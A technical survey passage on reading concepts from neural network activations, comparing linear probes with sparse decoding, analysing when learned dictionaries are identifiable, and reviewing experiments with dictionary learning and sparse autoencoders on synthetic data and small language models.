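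It takes k overlaps of size ε/k to produce an error of ε, so one overlap that large is not enough to make a probe fail. Garg and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to every set of N/(4k + 1) concepts. Each set must contain a pair in which one concept has a large overlap with the other's probe. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are at least 2kN such pairs. That is an average of at least 2k per concept, so at least one probe has 2k or more large overlaps, and at least k of these have the same sign. An input with only k of those same-sign concepts active, each at strength 1, pushes the probe's reading beyond ε even though the probe's own concept is absent.

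Thresholds do not change the order of this bound. For yes-or-no concepts, Garg and colleagues state the same lower bound for probes whose output only needs to be above a threshold exactly when their concept is present, so adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not help either. The ReLU helped on the line because inputs with both concepts were rare, but here a probe fails if it misreads even one combination, however rare.

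A network with several layers can use decoding methods that a linear probe cannot. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, can carry out iterative sparse decoding. A language model could therefore use concepts that no linear probe reads well, though Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

### One set of active concepts at a time

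Vompa asks a different question about linear readouts. Fix any set of at most k active concepts, with strengths between −1 and 1, and then draw all the concept directions independently and uniformly at random. Each probe again equals its concept's direction. If there is no noise, every reading is within ε of the true strength with probability at least 1 − q as long as

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/q).

The number of dimensions now grows in proportion to k, not k².

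The overlaps with random directions are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel. The interference from k concepts is typically about √(k/m), and at worst k times the largest overlap. Vompa shows that the interference on one probe exceeds ε with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/2k). Summing this bound over all N probes gives the formula above. If h also contains noise, the interference and noise together must stay within the tolerance ε.

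If every active concept has a strength of at least 2ε, a single threshold separates the active concepts from the inactive ones. Active concepts also receive slightly less interference, since a concept does not interfere with itself.

The formula is fairly tight. Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many settings, with up to 24 active concepts, 4,096 total concepts and 512 dimensions. As failures became rarer, the measured failure rate converged to an estimate that treats the interference as Gaussian.

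The two results are compatible because Vompa's guarantee holds for each set of active concepts separately, while Garg and colleagues require every probe to be right on every set. With a million concepts and k = 100, there are about 10⁴⁴² possible sets. If each has at most a 1% chance of failing over the random draw of W, then on average at most 1% of the sets fail, which could still be about 10⁴⁴⁰ sets on which some probe is wrong.

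We can also recover the k² from Vompa's bound by requiring success on all sets at once. The failure probabilities, summed over every set of k concepts and every choice of signs, must then be at most q. (Checking signs is enough because the worst case always has strengths of 1 or −1.) The logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k log(N/k), and the formula multiplies it by k, which gives the k² factor. For k = 100, the logarithmic term rises from 19 to about 1,106.

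The relevant guarantee depends on how the probe will be used. For typical text, a small failure rate is enough, provided the text resembles the random model. If an opponent can choose the input, or if unusual combinations of concepts are of interest, the guarantee has to cover every combination. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July". In ordinary text, Christmas and December occur together, and if their directions are similar, each strengthens the other's reading. A probe for Christmas can then depend on December also being present, which it isn't in "Christmas in July".

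### What the numbers mean

For a million concepts with 100 active, the formula for a sparse decoder, k ln(N/k), is about 920, and the formula for a linear probe, (k²/ln k) ln(N/k), is about 20,000. Both values set unknown constants to one, so they can't be taken as the number of dimensions needed. Vompa's bound has explicit constants and gives about 15,300 dimensions at ε = 0.5 and q = 0.01. With its constants set to one, k ln N would give only about 1,400.

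Another problem with the figure of 20,000 is that the premise of the lower bound requires ε to exceed 2.24 when N = 1,000,000 and k = 100. If strengths lie between −1 and 1, a probe that always reads zero is never off by more than 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound here. Garg and colleagues regard the premise as unimportant because they are mainly interested in k of order log N. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, and at ε = 0.5 the premise allows up to 36 active concepts.

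A simpler inequality can replace Alon's theorem and give a definite number. The rank of a matrix is at least the square of the sum of its diagonal entries, divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. In the proof, the sets have about 2,493 concepts. If the matrix is rescaled to have ones on the diagonal and its other entries are then at most 0.01, the inequality gives a rank of at least about 2,000. So at ε = 0.5, probes that work on every 100-sparse input need at least about 2,000 dimensions.

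Garg and colleagues' construction gives an upper bound of over 2.2 million dimensions, more than one per concept. Extending Vompa's bound to all sets and signs lowers the upper bound to about 885,000. The number of dimensions required for all inputs is therefore between 2,000 and 885,000, and 20,000 is no better supported than other values in that range.

| Decoder and inputs, for N = 1,000,000 and k = 100 | Dimensions | Status |
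|---|---|---|
| Sparse decoder, every input | 920 | Constant set to one |
| Basis pursuit, typical inputs, exact | About 1,300 | Critical value for random directions without noise |
| Linear probes, each fixed set of concepts, error 0.5 | 15,300 | Proven sufficient for random directions |
| Linear probes, every input | 20,000 | Constant set to one, premise not met |
| Linear probes, every input, error 0.5 | 2,000 to 885,000 | Lower and upper bounds with explicit constants |

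The fairest comparison in the table is between basis pursuit and linear probes on typical inputs, since both rows describe random directions without noise. Linear probes need about 12 times as many dimensions as basis pursuit. This ratio changes little with k, because the number of dimensions each method needs is roughly proportional to k. For linear probes, that number grows as k² only when they must work on every input.

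Basis pursuit recovers the concepts' strengths exactly, whereas a linear probe's readings may be off by 0.5. The number of dimensions in Vompa's bound grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error, so limiting the error to 0.1 would require about 382,000 dimensions. A linear probe is therefore much better suited to telling whether a concept is present than to measuring its strength.

These figures show how the number of dimensions required grows with the number of active concepts. For example, doubling the active concepts doubles the requirement for typical inputs and nearly quadruples it for all inputs. The figures do not show whether a particular layer of 4,000 dimensions can hold 100 active concepts, because the layer's directions are learned rather than random.

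### Directions that combine several concepts

Many of the properties that researchers probe for, such as whether a text is about pets, correspond to directions that combine several axes of concept space. To see how well such a direction can be read, give s concepts equal weight and take the probe

b = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₛ)/√s,

which has a length of about 1 if the directions are random. Suppose that k concepts are active at strength 1, and that only one of them is among the s.

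The active concept contributes 1/√s to the reading. Each of the other k − 1 active concepts has a random inner product with b, with mean zero and variance of about 1/m. Their sum has a standard deviation of about √(k/m). (The overlaps of the one active concept with the other s − 1 directions add no more than one further active concept would.) Dividing the signal by the noise gives

(1/√s) / √(k/m) = √(m/(sk)).

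For m = 4,096 and k = 100, this ratio is 6.4 for a single axis, 2.0 for a combination of 10 axes and 1.0 for a combination of 40.

At a ratio of 6.4, a threshold halfway between the two expected readings is 3.2 standard deviations from each, and the probe raises a false alarm on about 0.07% of inputs without the concept. That is too many if the concept is present on only one input in 10,000, because there would be about seven false alarms for every correct detection. With a threshold of 0.7, the probe would raise only about 4 false alarms in a million inputs and still find about 97 of the 100 with the concept. The halfway threshold gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time with 10 axes and about 31% with 40.

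A better-trained linear probe would not help much. If all concepts are equally common and independent, and their directions are random, the layer's activations vary about equally in every direction. The best weights for predicting the number of active pets are then proportional to the sum of the pet directions, which is the probe we started with.

The layer still contains the information, but it is hard to recover from the weighted sum, which adds the interference from all 40 axes when only one reading contains a signal. We could instead read the 40 axes separately and report a pet if any reading exceeds 0.5. With a false-alarm rate of 0.07% per axis, the total rate is at most about 2.7%. But this requires knowing the individual concept directions, and taking the largest of several readings is not a linear operation.

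The outlook is better when many of the axes are active together. If a of the s concepts are active, the signal rises to a/√s, while the noise stays about the same as long as a² is small compared with sk. The ratio becomes

a · √(m/(sk)).

When 10 of the 40 axes in a probe are active, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 10, which is better than for a single axis. A combination of s axes is as readable as a single axis when √s of them are active, which is six or seven for 40 axes. The active axes must also push the probe's output in the same direction. If the probe gives positive weight to some concepts and negative weight to others, as when it comes from subtracting one word's vector from another's, active concepts with opposite signs cancel.

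Positive sentiment may be a direction of this kind. An enthusiastic review might activate concepts for praise, enjoyment, recommendation and many others at once, so a probe can read their sum well even if it is spread over hundreds of axes. In the extreme case, the concepts always appear together in the same proportions, so the activations contain only their weighted sum. We could just as well count that sum as one concept with its own axis.

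## Finding the concept axes when they are unknown

The decoders described so far start from a known projection matrix W. For a trained network, researchers have to estimate W as well.

### Reconstruction alone cannot fix the axes

Let M be any invertible N-by-N matrix. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that

h = Wz = (WM)(M⁻¹z).

WM is another dictionary and M⁻¹z another concept vector, and together they reproduce every activation vector exactly. More data can't help us choose between the two descriptions, because both give the same activation vector for every possible input.

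For example, let w₁ be the direction for cats and w₂ the direction for cheerfulness. We can replace them with w₁′ = 0.71w₁ + 0.71w₂ and w₂′ = 0.71w₂ − 0.71w₁. The strengths for the cheerful cat change from (1, 0.7) to (1.20, −0.21), but the sum of the directions weighted by the strengths stays the same. The first new axis is a blend of cats and cheerfulness, and the second is the contrast between them, cheerfulness minus cats.

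Sparsity gives a reason to prefer the original axes. A text about a cat with no particular mood has strengths (1, 0) on the original axes and (0.71, −0.71) on the new ones, so the new description needs two active concepts instead of one. This reason applies only if some texts contain one concept without the other. If every text about a cat were cheerful and every cheerful text were about a cat, the original description would always need two active concepts, and sparsity would no longer favor it.

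We can always list the concepts in a different order, double a direction and halve its strengths, or reverse the signs of both, and still get the same vectors. These changes are harmless because each axis still stands for the same concept. We can remove the choice of scale by fixing the length of every direction at 1, and the choice of sign by requiring non-negative strengths.

### How varied supports make the dictionary unique

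Uniqueness theorems for dictionaries place a condition on W and require the concept vectors to be varied enough. When both conditions hold, the true dictionary is the only one, apart from the harmless changes, that reproduces the data with the same number of concepts and the same limit on active concepts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, credit such results to Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), Hillar and Sommer (2015), and Garfinkle and Hillar (2019).

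The following conditions are sufficient, and the proof is short. Let C be the number of ways to choose k concepts out of N. Suppose that

- the spark of W is greater than 2k, so that different k-sparse vectors have different projections;
- every set of k concepts occurs as a support;
- for each support, the data contain more than (k − 1)C inputs, and the concept vectors of any k of them are linearly independent.

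Now let W′ be any other dictionary of N directions in which every activation vector is a combination of at most k directions. Take the inputs with one support S. Each of their activation vectors is a combination of some set of k directions from W′, and there are only C such sets. If there are more than (k − 1)C inputs, some k of them must share the same set T. The activation vectors of those k inputs are linearly independent, so they span the same k-dimensional subspace as the directions of S. They also lie in the span of the k directions of T, so T spans that subspace too.

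Different supports span different subspaces because the spark is greater than 2k, so each support S has a different partner T. Both dictionaries have C sets of k directions, so every such set in W′ is the partner of some support S.

If two supports have j concepts in common, their subspaces meet in exactly j dimensions, so their partners share at most j directions. Each set of k directions is the partner of exactly one support, so the total overlap, added up over all pairs of sets, is the same in both dictionaries. No pair of partners can therefore share fewer than j directions. If two supports have only concept i in common, their subspaces meet in the line along wᵢ, and the one direction their partners share must lie on that line. Every direction in W′ is therefore a multiple of one in W. The concept vectors also agree up to order, sign and scale, because the spark condition makes them unique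 once the dictionary is known.

For 16 concepts with 2 active, C is 120 and the proof requires 121 inputs on each support, or 14,520 in total. For a million concepts with 10 active, no dataset could contain even one input for each support. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that weaker conditions on the variety of supports can be enough, but the supports still have to separate the concepts from each other.

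Real concepts can violate this requirement. A text about a cat is also about an animal, so the cat axis is never active without the animal axis. Peng and colleagues use an identity that shows the consequence. For any λ,

z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)w₁ + z₂(w₂ − λw₁).

Let concept 1 be animals and concept 2 be cats. The right-hand side has the same number of active concepts as the left, and no negative strengths if λ is positive. So we cannot tell from the activations whether the direction for cats is w₂ or w₂ − 0.5w₁. Each concept is active on the same texts in both dictionaries, but the strength of the animals concept differs.

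### Dictionary learning

A uniqueness theorem does not provide a way to find the dictionary. The usual method is *dictionary learning*, which looks for a dictionary W and concept vectors that minimise the LASSO objective, summed over all inputs, with no direction longer than 1. Without this limit, lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths could make the penalty arbitrarily small.

Minimising over W and the concept vectors together is hard, but each half is easy when the other stays fixed. Dictionary learning therefore starts from a guess, often random directions, and alternates between two steps:

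1. Keep W fixed and decode every activation vector, for example with FISTA.
2. Keep the concept vectors fixed, refit W to the activation vectors by least squares, and shorten any direction that is too long.

Neither step increases the total if each finds its own minimum, but the alternation can settle on the wrong dictionary. Suppose three concepts have directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane, each input contains exactly one of them at strength 1, and the decoder uses only the best direction for each input. The initial guesses are at 22.5, 85 and 96 degrees. The first guess is the best match for the inputs at 0 and 45 degrees, and refitting leaves it at 22.5 degrees, halfway between them. The second is the best match for the inputs at 90 degrees, so refitting moves it to 90 degrees. The third is not the best match for any input. Further rounds change nothing, so the method has merged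 two concepts and left one direction unused, even though a perfect dictionary exists.

### Dictionaries of the wrong size

The classical theorems compare dictionaries with the same N and k, but nobody knows either number for a language model. Peng and colleagues prove a theorem that allows both to differ. It assumes that h = Wz holds exactly, that strengths are non-negative, and that W keeps k-sparse vectors apart by a fixed margin, as decoding under noise also requires. It also assumes that, for every set of k concepts, the combinations of strengths that occur don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

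Suppose another dictionary also reproduces every activation vector exactly and keeps the same margin at its own level of sparsity. The theorem shows that it must use at least k active directions for some input. If it has fewer than N directions in total, it must use at least 2k active directions for some input. If it has the same N and k, it must be the true dictionary, possibly in a different order.

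Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary that saves a word by replacing "tree" and "sidewalk" with "sidewalktree". The usual view from a window then takes one word, but a tree on its own takes two, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The proof links each true direction to the directions in a competing set that make it up. If the competing set never needs 2k active directions, Hall's theorem on matchings pairs every true direction with a different competing direction, so the competing set cannot be smaller than the original. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and have published machine-checked proofs.

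All this assumes that an exact sparse dictionary exists. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a dictionary together with an encoder that predicts the concept vector in one pass. They often find different directions when researchers change their size or even just the random seed.

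A second theorem may explain some of this variation. Suppose no concept always accompanies another, and a dictionary with n directions, fewer than N, uses the correct k and has a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. The dictionary then approximately recovers every concept whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all concepts after the n most common. As n grows, the dictionary recovers more of the common concepts and keeps those it already had. However, the guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the j-th most common concept is proportional to 1/j², the guarantee covers only about √n concepts, up to an unknown constant, although simulations recovered a much larger share.

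Peng and colleagues tested the consequences on two models that turn texts into vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions on about 90 million texts and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 73% of the directions in the 4,096-direction SAE for one model, and 69% for the other, had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

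This is more stability than one would expect if SAE directions were arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the shared directions are the true concept directions. SAEs with the same design, trained on similar text, could merge the same correlated concepts in the same way. Peng and colleagues describe such mergers in a medium-sized SAE, where the directions for words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as" each included part of the direction for words starting with "a". The largest SAE had separate directions for all of them. But they used the largest SAE's directions as stand-ins for the true ones, so this comparison can't reveal the largest SAE's mistakes.

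### What training on labels can guarantee

A network might also fail to produce activations that a sparse decoder can use. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study when training on labels prevents this. They assume that the label probabilities depend on a k-sparse z only through Az, a vector of r coordinates, where A has spark greater than 2k. They also assume that the layer has at least r dimensions and that training finds the global minimum of the classification loss over the whole population of inputs.

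Under these assumptions, the part of the layer that affects the classifier's output equals Wz for some W with the same null space as A. This part is linear in z because the network's predicted probabilities have to match the true ones. If W mapped two concept vectors with different values of Az to the same point, the classifier would give both the same prediction and be wrong about at least one. Different k-sparse vectors therefore remain distinct. If r exceeds the number of dimensions, the best encoder is in general nonlinear, and h = Wz no longer holds.

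The theorem guarantees that z can be decoded if W is known, but W cannot be read directly from the network. Zhou and Klindt ran an experiment with 16 concepts, one to three of them active, and a layer of 8 dimensions. With W known, a LASSO decoder recovered the concept vectors almost perfectly. Linear regression explained about half of the variance, consistent with the m/N limit for linear readouts.

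The experiments with W unknown measured recovery by the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). It pairs recovered coordinates one-to-one with true concepts so that their total correlation across inputs is as high as possible, then averages the correlations. The MCC is 1 if the concepts are correct up to order and positive scale. Dictionary learning reached about 0.86 with one active concept and did notably worse with two or three. The one-concept case is the easiest because all activation vectors lie on 16 lines, but even there the algorithm fell short of what the uniqueness theorem allows.

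### New combinations of known concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ask whether the recovered concepts remain correct when they appear in combinations absent from the training data. Their smallest example has three directions in a plane, which we can place 120 degrees apart, with w₁ twice as long as the other two. Each training input contains either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The task is to tell whether z₁ is above 0.5.

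The probe b = (0.5, 0.29) is perpendicular to w₂, and its output is z₁ − 0.5z₃. On inputs with concepts 1 and 2 this equals z₁, and on inputs with concepts 2 and 3 it is never positive, so a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors in training. But on new inputs with concepts 1 and 3, the probe misses every case where z₁ is between 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.5z₃. This happens on a quarter of these inputs, so accuracy falls to 75%. A sparse decoder that is given the directions still works, because no two non-negative vectors with at most two active concepts have the same projection here.

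An SAE can fail for a similar reason. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder, it recovered the concept vectors almost perfectly for combinations seen in training, but it decoded every input with the new combination as if the input contained one of the training pairs.

The larger experiments use random Gaussian projections and strengths drawn evenly between 0 and 1. In training, concept 1 occurs only with concepts from the first half of the list, while inputs without it can mix both halves. In the test for new combinations, concept 1 occurs only with concepts from the second half. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare four approaches:

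- FISTA with the true dictionary, as a reference for what is possible;
- dictionary learning that alternates between FISTA and updates of the dictionary;
- several kinds of SAE, which differ mainly in how the encoder sets latents to zero;
- linear probes on the activations, which have the advantage of training on the correct answers.

They measure recovery by the MCC. To measure accuracy, they train the same kind of classifier on each method's output to predict whether z₁ is above 0.5.

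### Results from 50 to 10,000 concepts

With 10 active concepts, FISTA with the true dictionary did well at every size from N = 50 to N = 10,000, with an accuracy of about 97% on new combinations. The paper gives two lower bounds for FISTA's MCC, 0.95 in the results and 0.83 in the conclusion. The first may refer to familiar combinations and the second to new ones, since the results section describes its MCC figures as in-distribution, but neither the paper nor its corrigendum explains the difference. The safer reading is that the MCC was at least 0.83.

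Dictionary learning worked well up to about 500 concepts, where it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. By N = 10,000, its MCC had dropped to about 0.3 and it was less accurate than the probe. It was about equally inaccurate on familiar and new combinations, which suggests the dictionary was wrong in general, not just for the withheld pairs. SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

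Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning does not yet scale. But their sweep can't fully separate poor scaling from a shortage of data, because it used 5,000 training inputs at every size. With 10 active concepts per input, each concept occurs about 100 times on average when N = 500 but only about 5 times when N = 10,000.

In a separate experiment with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, dictionary learning's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training inputs (about 10 occurrences per concept) to about 0.98 with 1,000 inputs (about 100 occurrences per concept). With 1,000 inputs, its accuracy on new combinations was 88%, compared with 68% for the probe. In both experiments, dictionary learning succeeded at about 100 occurrences per concept and did poorly at 10 or fewer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not test whether more data would make it succeed at N = 10,000.

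The SAEs still performed poorly at N = 100 when given more data. Two kinds levelled off at an MCC of about 0.35 to 0.45, even with up to 100,000 inputs, and a third fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions, for 50 to 200 concepts with 3 to 10 active. With the true dictionary, FISTA changed sharply from failure to near-perfect recovery at about

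m = 2k ln(N/k),

which is 46 dimensions for 100 concepts with 10 active. Dictionary learning showed the same transition but needed more dimensions. The SAEs improved gradually and then stopped at an MCC between 0.2 and 0.5, even with enough dimensions for the other methods to succeed.

### Replacing the encoder

An SAE can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder chooses the wrong concepts. To tell these apart, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary but replaced the encoder with FISTA. For a fixed dictionary and penalty, FISTA approaches the same minimum from any starting point, so the remaining errors must come from the dictionary or the penalty. Varying the penalty over three orders of magnitude did not close the gap to the true dictionary.

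Most SAEs had an MCC between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either decoder, while dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the problems it could solve. The SAE directions had the right lengths but pointed the wrong way. At N = 5,000, their cosines with the true directions were typically 0.2 to 0.35. A cosine of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of 76 degrees, so the learned direction for cats would be far from the true one. No decoder can correct this by choosing better strengths. Dictionary learning did no better at this size, with a cosine of about 0.25.

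The replacement sometimes helped. At N = 5,000, a well-chosen penalty raised the MCC of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4. The clearest case was the Top-K SAE, whose encoder keeps only the k largest latents. At N = 100, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. Only about half of the concepts chosen by its own encoder were correct, so the encoder was a serious problem even though the dictionary was fairly good. The paper is inconsistent about whether the Top-K dictionary stays good at larger N. The text describes its advantage as vanishing, but one figure caption puts its cosine above 0.9 at every size.

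The encoder was replaced only after training. An SAE learns its dictionary by minimising the errors of its own encoder, so a poor encoder may have caused the poor dictionary. The experiment shows that a better encoder is usually not enough to repair a trained SAE, but the original encoder may still have done harm during training.

Starting dictionary learning from a trained SAE's dictionary can reduce the number of updates needed. At N = 100, dictionary learning reached an MCC of 0.94 within 5 rounds of updates when it started from the Top-K SAE's dictionary, compared with about 50 rounds from a random start. This advantage disappeared for N of 5,000 or more.

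### Small differences on language models

The true concept vectors of a real language model are unknown, so the MCC can't be computed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead trained classifiers on eight text datasets, on topics such as occupations, product reviews and programming languages. They used activations from the small language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with learned dictionaries of 2,048 and 16,384 directions.

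| Average test accuracy | Raw activations | SAE | Dictionary learning with FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

(The table with the Pythia results has a caption that names Gemma, but the text assigns these figures to Pythia.)

On Gemma, dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. Its average lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 points on each model. With 1,000 test texts per dataset, as in the Pythia experiment, that is fewer than two more correct answers per dataset. The averages come from three random seeds, which measure variation from training but not from the choice of datasets. The experiment shows that decoding each input separately is practical with a dictionary of this size.

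The order of the methods is consistent with dictionary learning recovering the concepts better, but accuracy on these datasets is weak evidence of that, because a classifier can combine many wrong directions and still predict the label. In the synthetic experiments with 10,000 concepts, the linear probes had an MCC of only 0.07. Yet when a new input with z₁ above 0.5 was paired with one from the rest, the best single readout gave the first a higher score in about 93% of pairs.

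These datasets also can't confirm the finding about new combinations, because the training and test texts come from the same distribution. If reviews that mention refunds are nearly always negative in both sets, a classifier can score well by detecting mentions of refunds instead of negative sentiment. The probe in the three-concept example scored perfectly on this kind of test. To expose the shortcut, researchers would have to withhold known combinations from training, such as positive reviews that mention refunds, and test on them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark does this for concepts in natural text.

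## How sparse autoencoders build in the assumption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) skips the search that dictionary learning with FISTA runs for each input's code, so it uses little enough compute to train on hundreds of millions of tokens (words and word fragments). Its design and training loss make the codes sparse whether or not the network's own concepts are.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation vector h into a code a, with one number for each latent. The decoder turns the code into a reconstruction ĥ:

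a = σ(E(h − b) + c), ĥ = Da + b.

The columns of D are the learned dictionary. The decoder adds the vector b to every reconstruction, c contains one offset for each latent, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that sets most latents to zero. Each row of E is a linear probe, so each latent is a probe's reading with an offset and σ applied.

The basic training loss, averaged over inputs, is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

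with the directions in D kept at a fixed length. As with any dictionary, reconstruction alone would not favor the concept directions. An SAE with two latents for each neuron, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, could copy h perfectly.

### What each kind of SAE assumes

Suppose the encoder's readings for the cheerful cat, before σ, are 1.0 for cats, 0.7 for cheerfulness, 0.3 for lynxes and 0.1 for French. The last two are interference, but a plain ReLU would keep all four. Under the penalty on absolute values, even small readings add to the loss, so training tends to lower the offsets. If each offset falls by 0.2, French drops to zero, but the strengths of cats and cheerfulness also shrink.

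A *TopK* SAE keeps the k largest readings unchanged and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK* does this across a batch of inputs, so some inputs get more than k latents and others fewer. A *JumpReLU* SAE gives each latent a threshold and keeps readings above it unchanged.

| Design | Code in the example | Assumption about the number of active concepts | Assumption about their strength |
|---|---|---|---|
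| ReLU with absolute-value penalty | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | It can vary, but each one adds to the loss | Strong concepts cost more than weak ones |
| TopK with k = 2 | 1.0, 0.7, 0, 0 | It is the same for every input | Active concepts give the largest readings |
| BatchTopK | Depends on the rest of the batch | Its average is fixed | Readings are comparable between inputs |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | 1.0, 0.7, 0, 0 | It can vary | No active concept is below its threshold |

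If the reconstruction error is Gaussian noise, minimizing the loss with the absolute-value penalty finds the most probable code under a prior proportional to exp(−λ‖a‖₁), with λ scaled to the noise. This prior is a product of one factor for each latent, so it treats the strengths of different concepts as independent. It also makes large strengths exponentially rarer than small ones.

Researchers call the average number of active latents *L0*. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains that TopK and BatchTopK set L0 directly, while the other designs adjust it through a coefficient in the loss. L0 therefore does not measure how many concepts a text contains. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations from one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, varying only L0, from 80 to 320.

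### What a single pass cannot recover

The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the best code an encoder can predict and the code a full search would find. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU always has this gap when N exceeds m. The proof assumes that any two concepts can be active together and that W has the restricted isometry property, so that a sparse decoder could recover every code. It also requires the encoder to recover every sparse code exactly.

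Their proof uses the rank of a matrix. For non-negative strengths, let P = EW, so that the reading of latent i is the sum of Pᵢⱼzⱼ over all concepts j. If only concept i is active, at strength 1, latent i must output 1, so Pᵢᵢ = 1. If concept j is also active at strength 1, latent i must still output 1, so Pᵢᵢ + Pᵢⱼ = 1 and Pᵢⱼ = 0. Since this holds for every pair, P is the identity matrix. This is impossible because P has rank at most m and the identity has rank N, which is also why perfect linear probes are impossible. O'Neill and colleagues wrote the proof for a ReLU without offsets. The same steps apply to TopK and JumpReLU, because both leave the readings of active latents unchanged.

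In the earlier example with three directions at 120 degrees, this gap appeared when readouts with a ReLU turned (1, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0). The theorem does not specify how large the errors must be or how often they occur. O'Neill and colleagues point out that their theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that one-pass encoders can recover codes successfully, since those proofs allow small errors or occasional failures on random codes.

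The gap in their experiments was moderate. With 16 concepts, 8 dimensions and 3 active concepts, adding a hidden layer of 1,024 units to encoders trained directly on the correct codes raised the MCC by about 0.1. When both the codes and the dictionary were unknown, sparse coding, which searches for each code, had an MCC over 10% higher than the SAE's. Some of that lead may come from the negative strengths in the synthetic data, which a ReLU cannot output.

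On GPT-2 Small, a more powerful encoder helped, but an iterative search did not. O'Neill and colleagues had one copy of a language model describe each latent and another copy predict from the description which examples would activate it. The median F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the SAE and the iterative method. They suspect they had not trained the iterative method well. Interpretability researchers have also long worried that a more powerful encoder might compute a concept that the network itself never uses.

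### Encoders with several steps

An iterative encoder avoids the rank limit because its later readings depend on which latents it has already chosen. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds one such encoder, matching pursuit, into an SAE. Each step leaves a residual perpendicular to the direction just chosen. In practice, the residual is often also nearly perpendicular to the directions chosen earlier, even though the encoder does not refit their coefficients.

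This design suits hierarchies in which directions at different levels are nearly perpendicular but directions at the same level overlap. For example, "cat" and "lynx" could have similar directions if both are perpendicular to "animal". The encoder could select "animal" first and then search for the species in what remains.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates a classical guarantee that, with unlimited steps, matching pursuit reconstructs whatever part of h the dictionary can express. This does not establish that the chosen concepts are correct, because even a random dictionary with more directions than dimensions can usually express all of h.

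Iterative encoders also need more computation, because each step compares the residual with the whole dictionary. Mendoza-Smith reduces the computation by restricting each learned direction to a few neurons. For the language model Qwen2.5-3B, an SAE with seven neurons per direction kept 84% of the dense SAE's score on a test of how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. Its decoder needed 293 times fewer learned values.

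### Disagreement between training seeds

If SAE latents are the network's concepts, then two SAEs that differ only in their random seed should find the same latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, propose three changes to a TopK SAE to make this more likely:

- *AbsTopK* keeps the k readings with the largest absolute values, so latents can be negative. TopK SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, which waste latents and make the dictionary highly coherent.
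- A regulariser makes the restricted isometry property hold approximately for combinations of latents that are likely to be active. For two directions with a cosine of 0.5, the eigenvalues of their matrix of inner products are 1.5 and 0.5. The regulariser penalizes the average squared difference of the eigenvalues from 1, which is 0.25 here.
- The encoder takes five steps. In each step it adds a learned matrix S times the previous code to E(h − b), then applies AbsTopK. In ISTA, the matrix I − τWᵀW plays the role of S and removes interference from concepts that are already active.

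They prove that two such SAEs nearly agree, apart from the order and signs of the latents, if their reconstruction errors are small, the approximate isometry holds, and the active latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. A learned dictionary is more likely to meet this isometry condition than the classical isometry condition, because the classical condition also covers combinations of latents that no text contains.

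They tested the changes one after another, with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, in 768 dimensions. *Overlap* is the number of latents active in both SAEs after matching, divided by the number active in at least one.

| SAE | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| AbsTopK with regulariser | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
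| Also with five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

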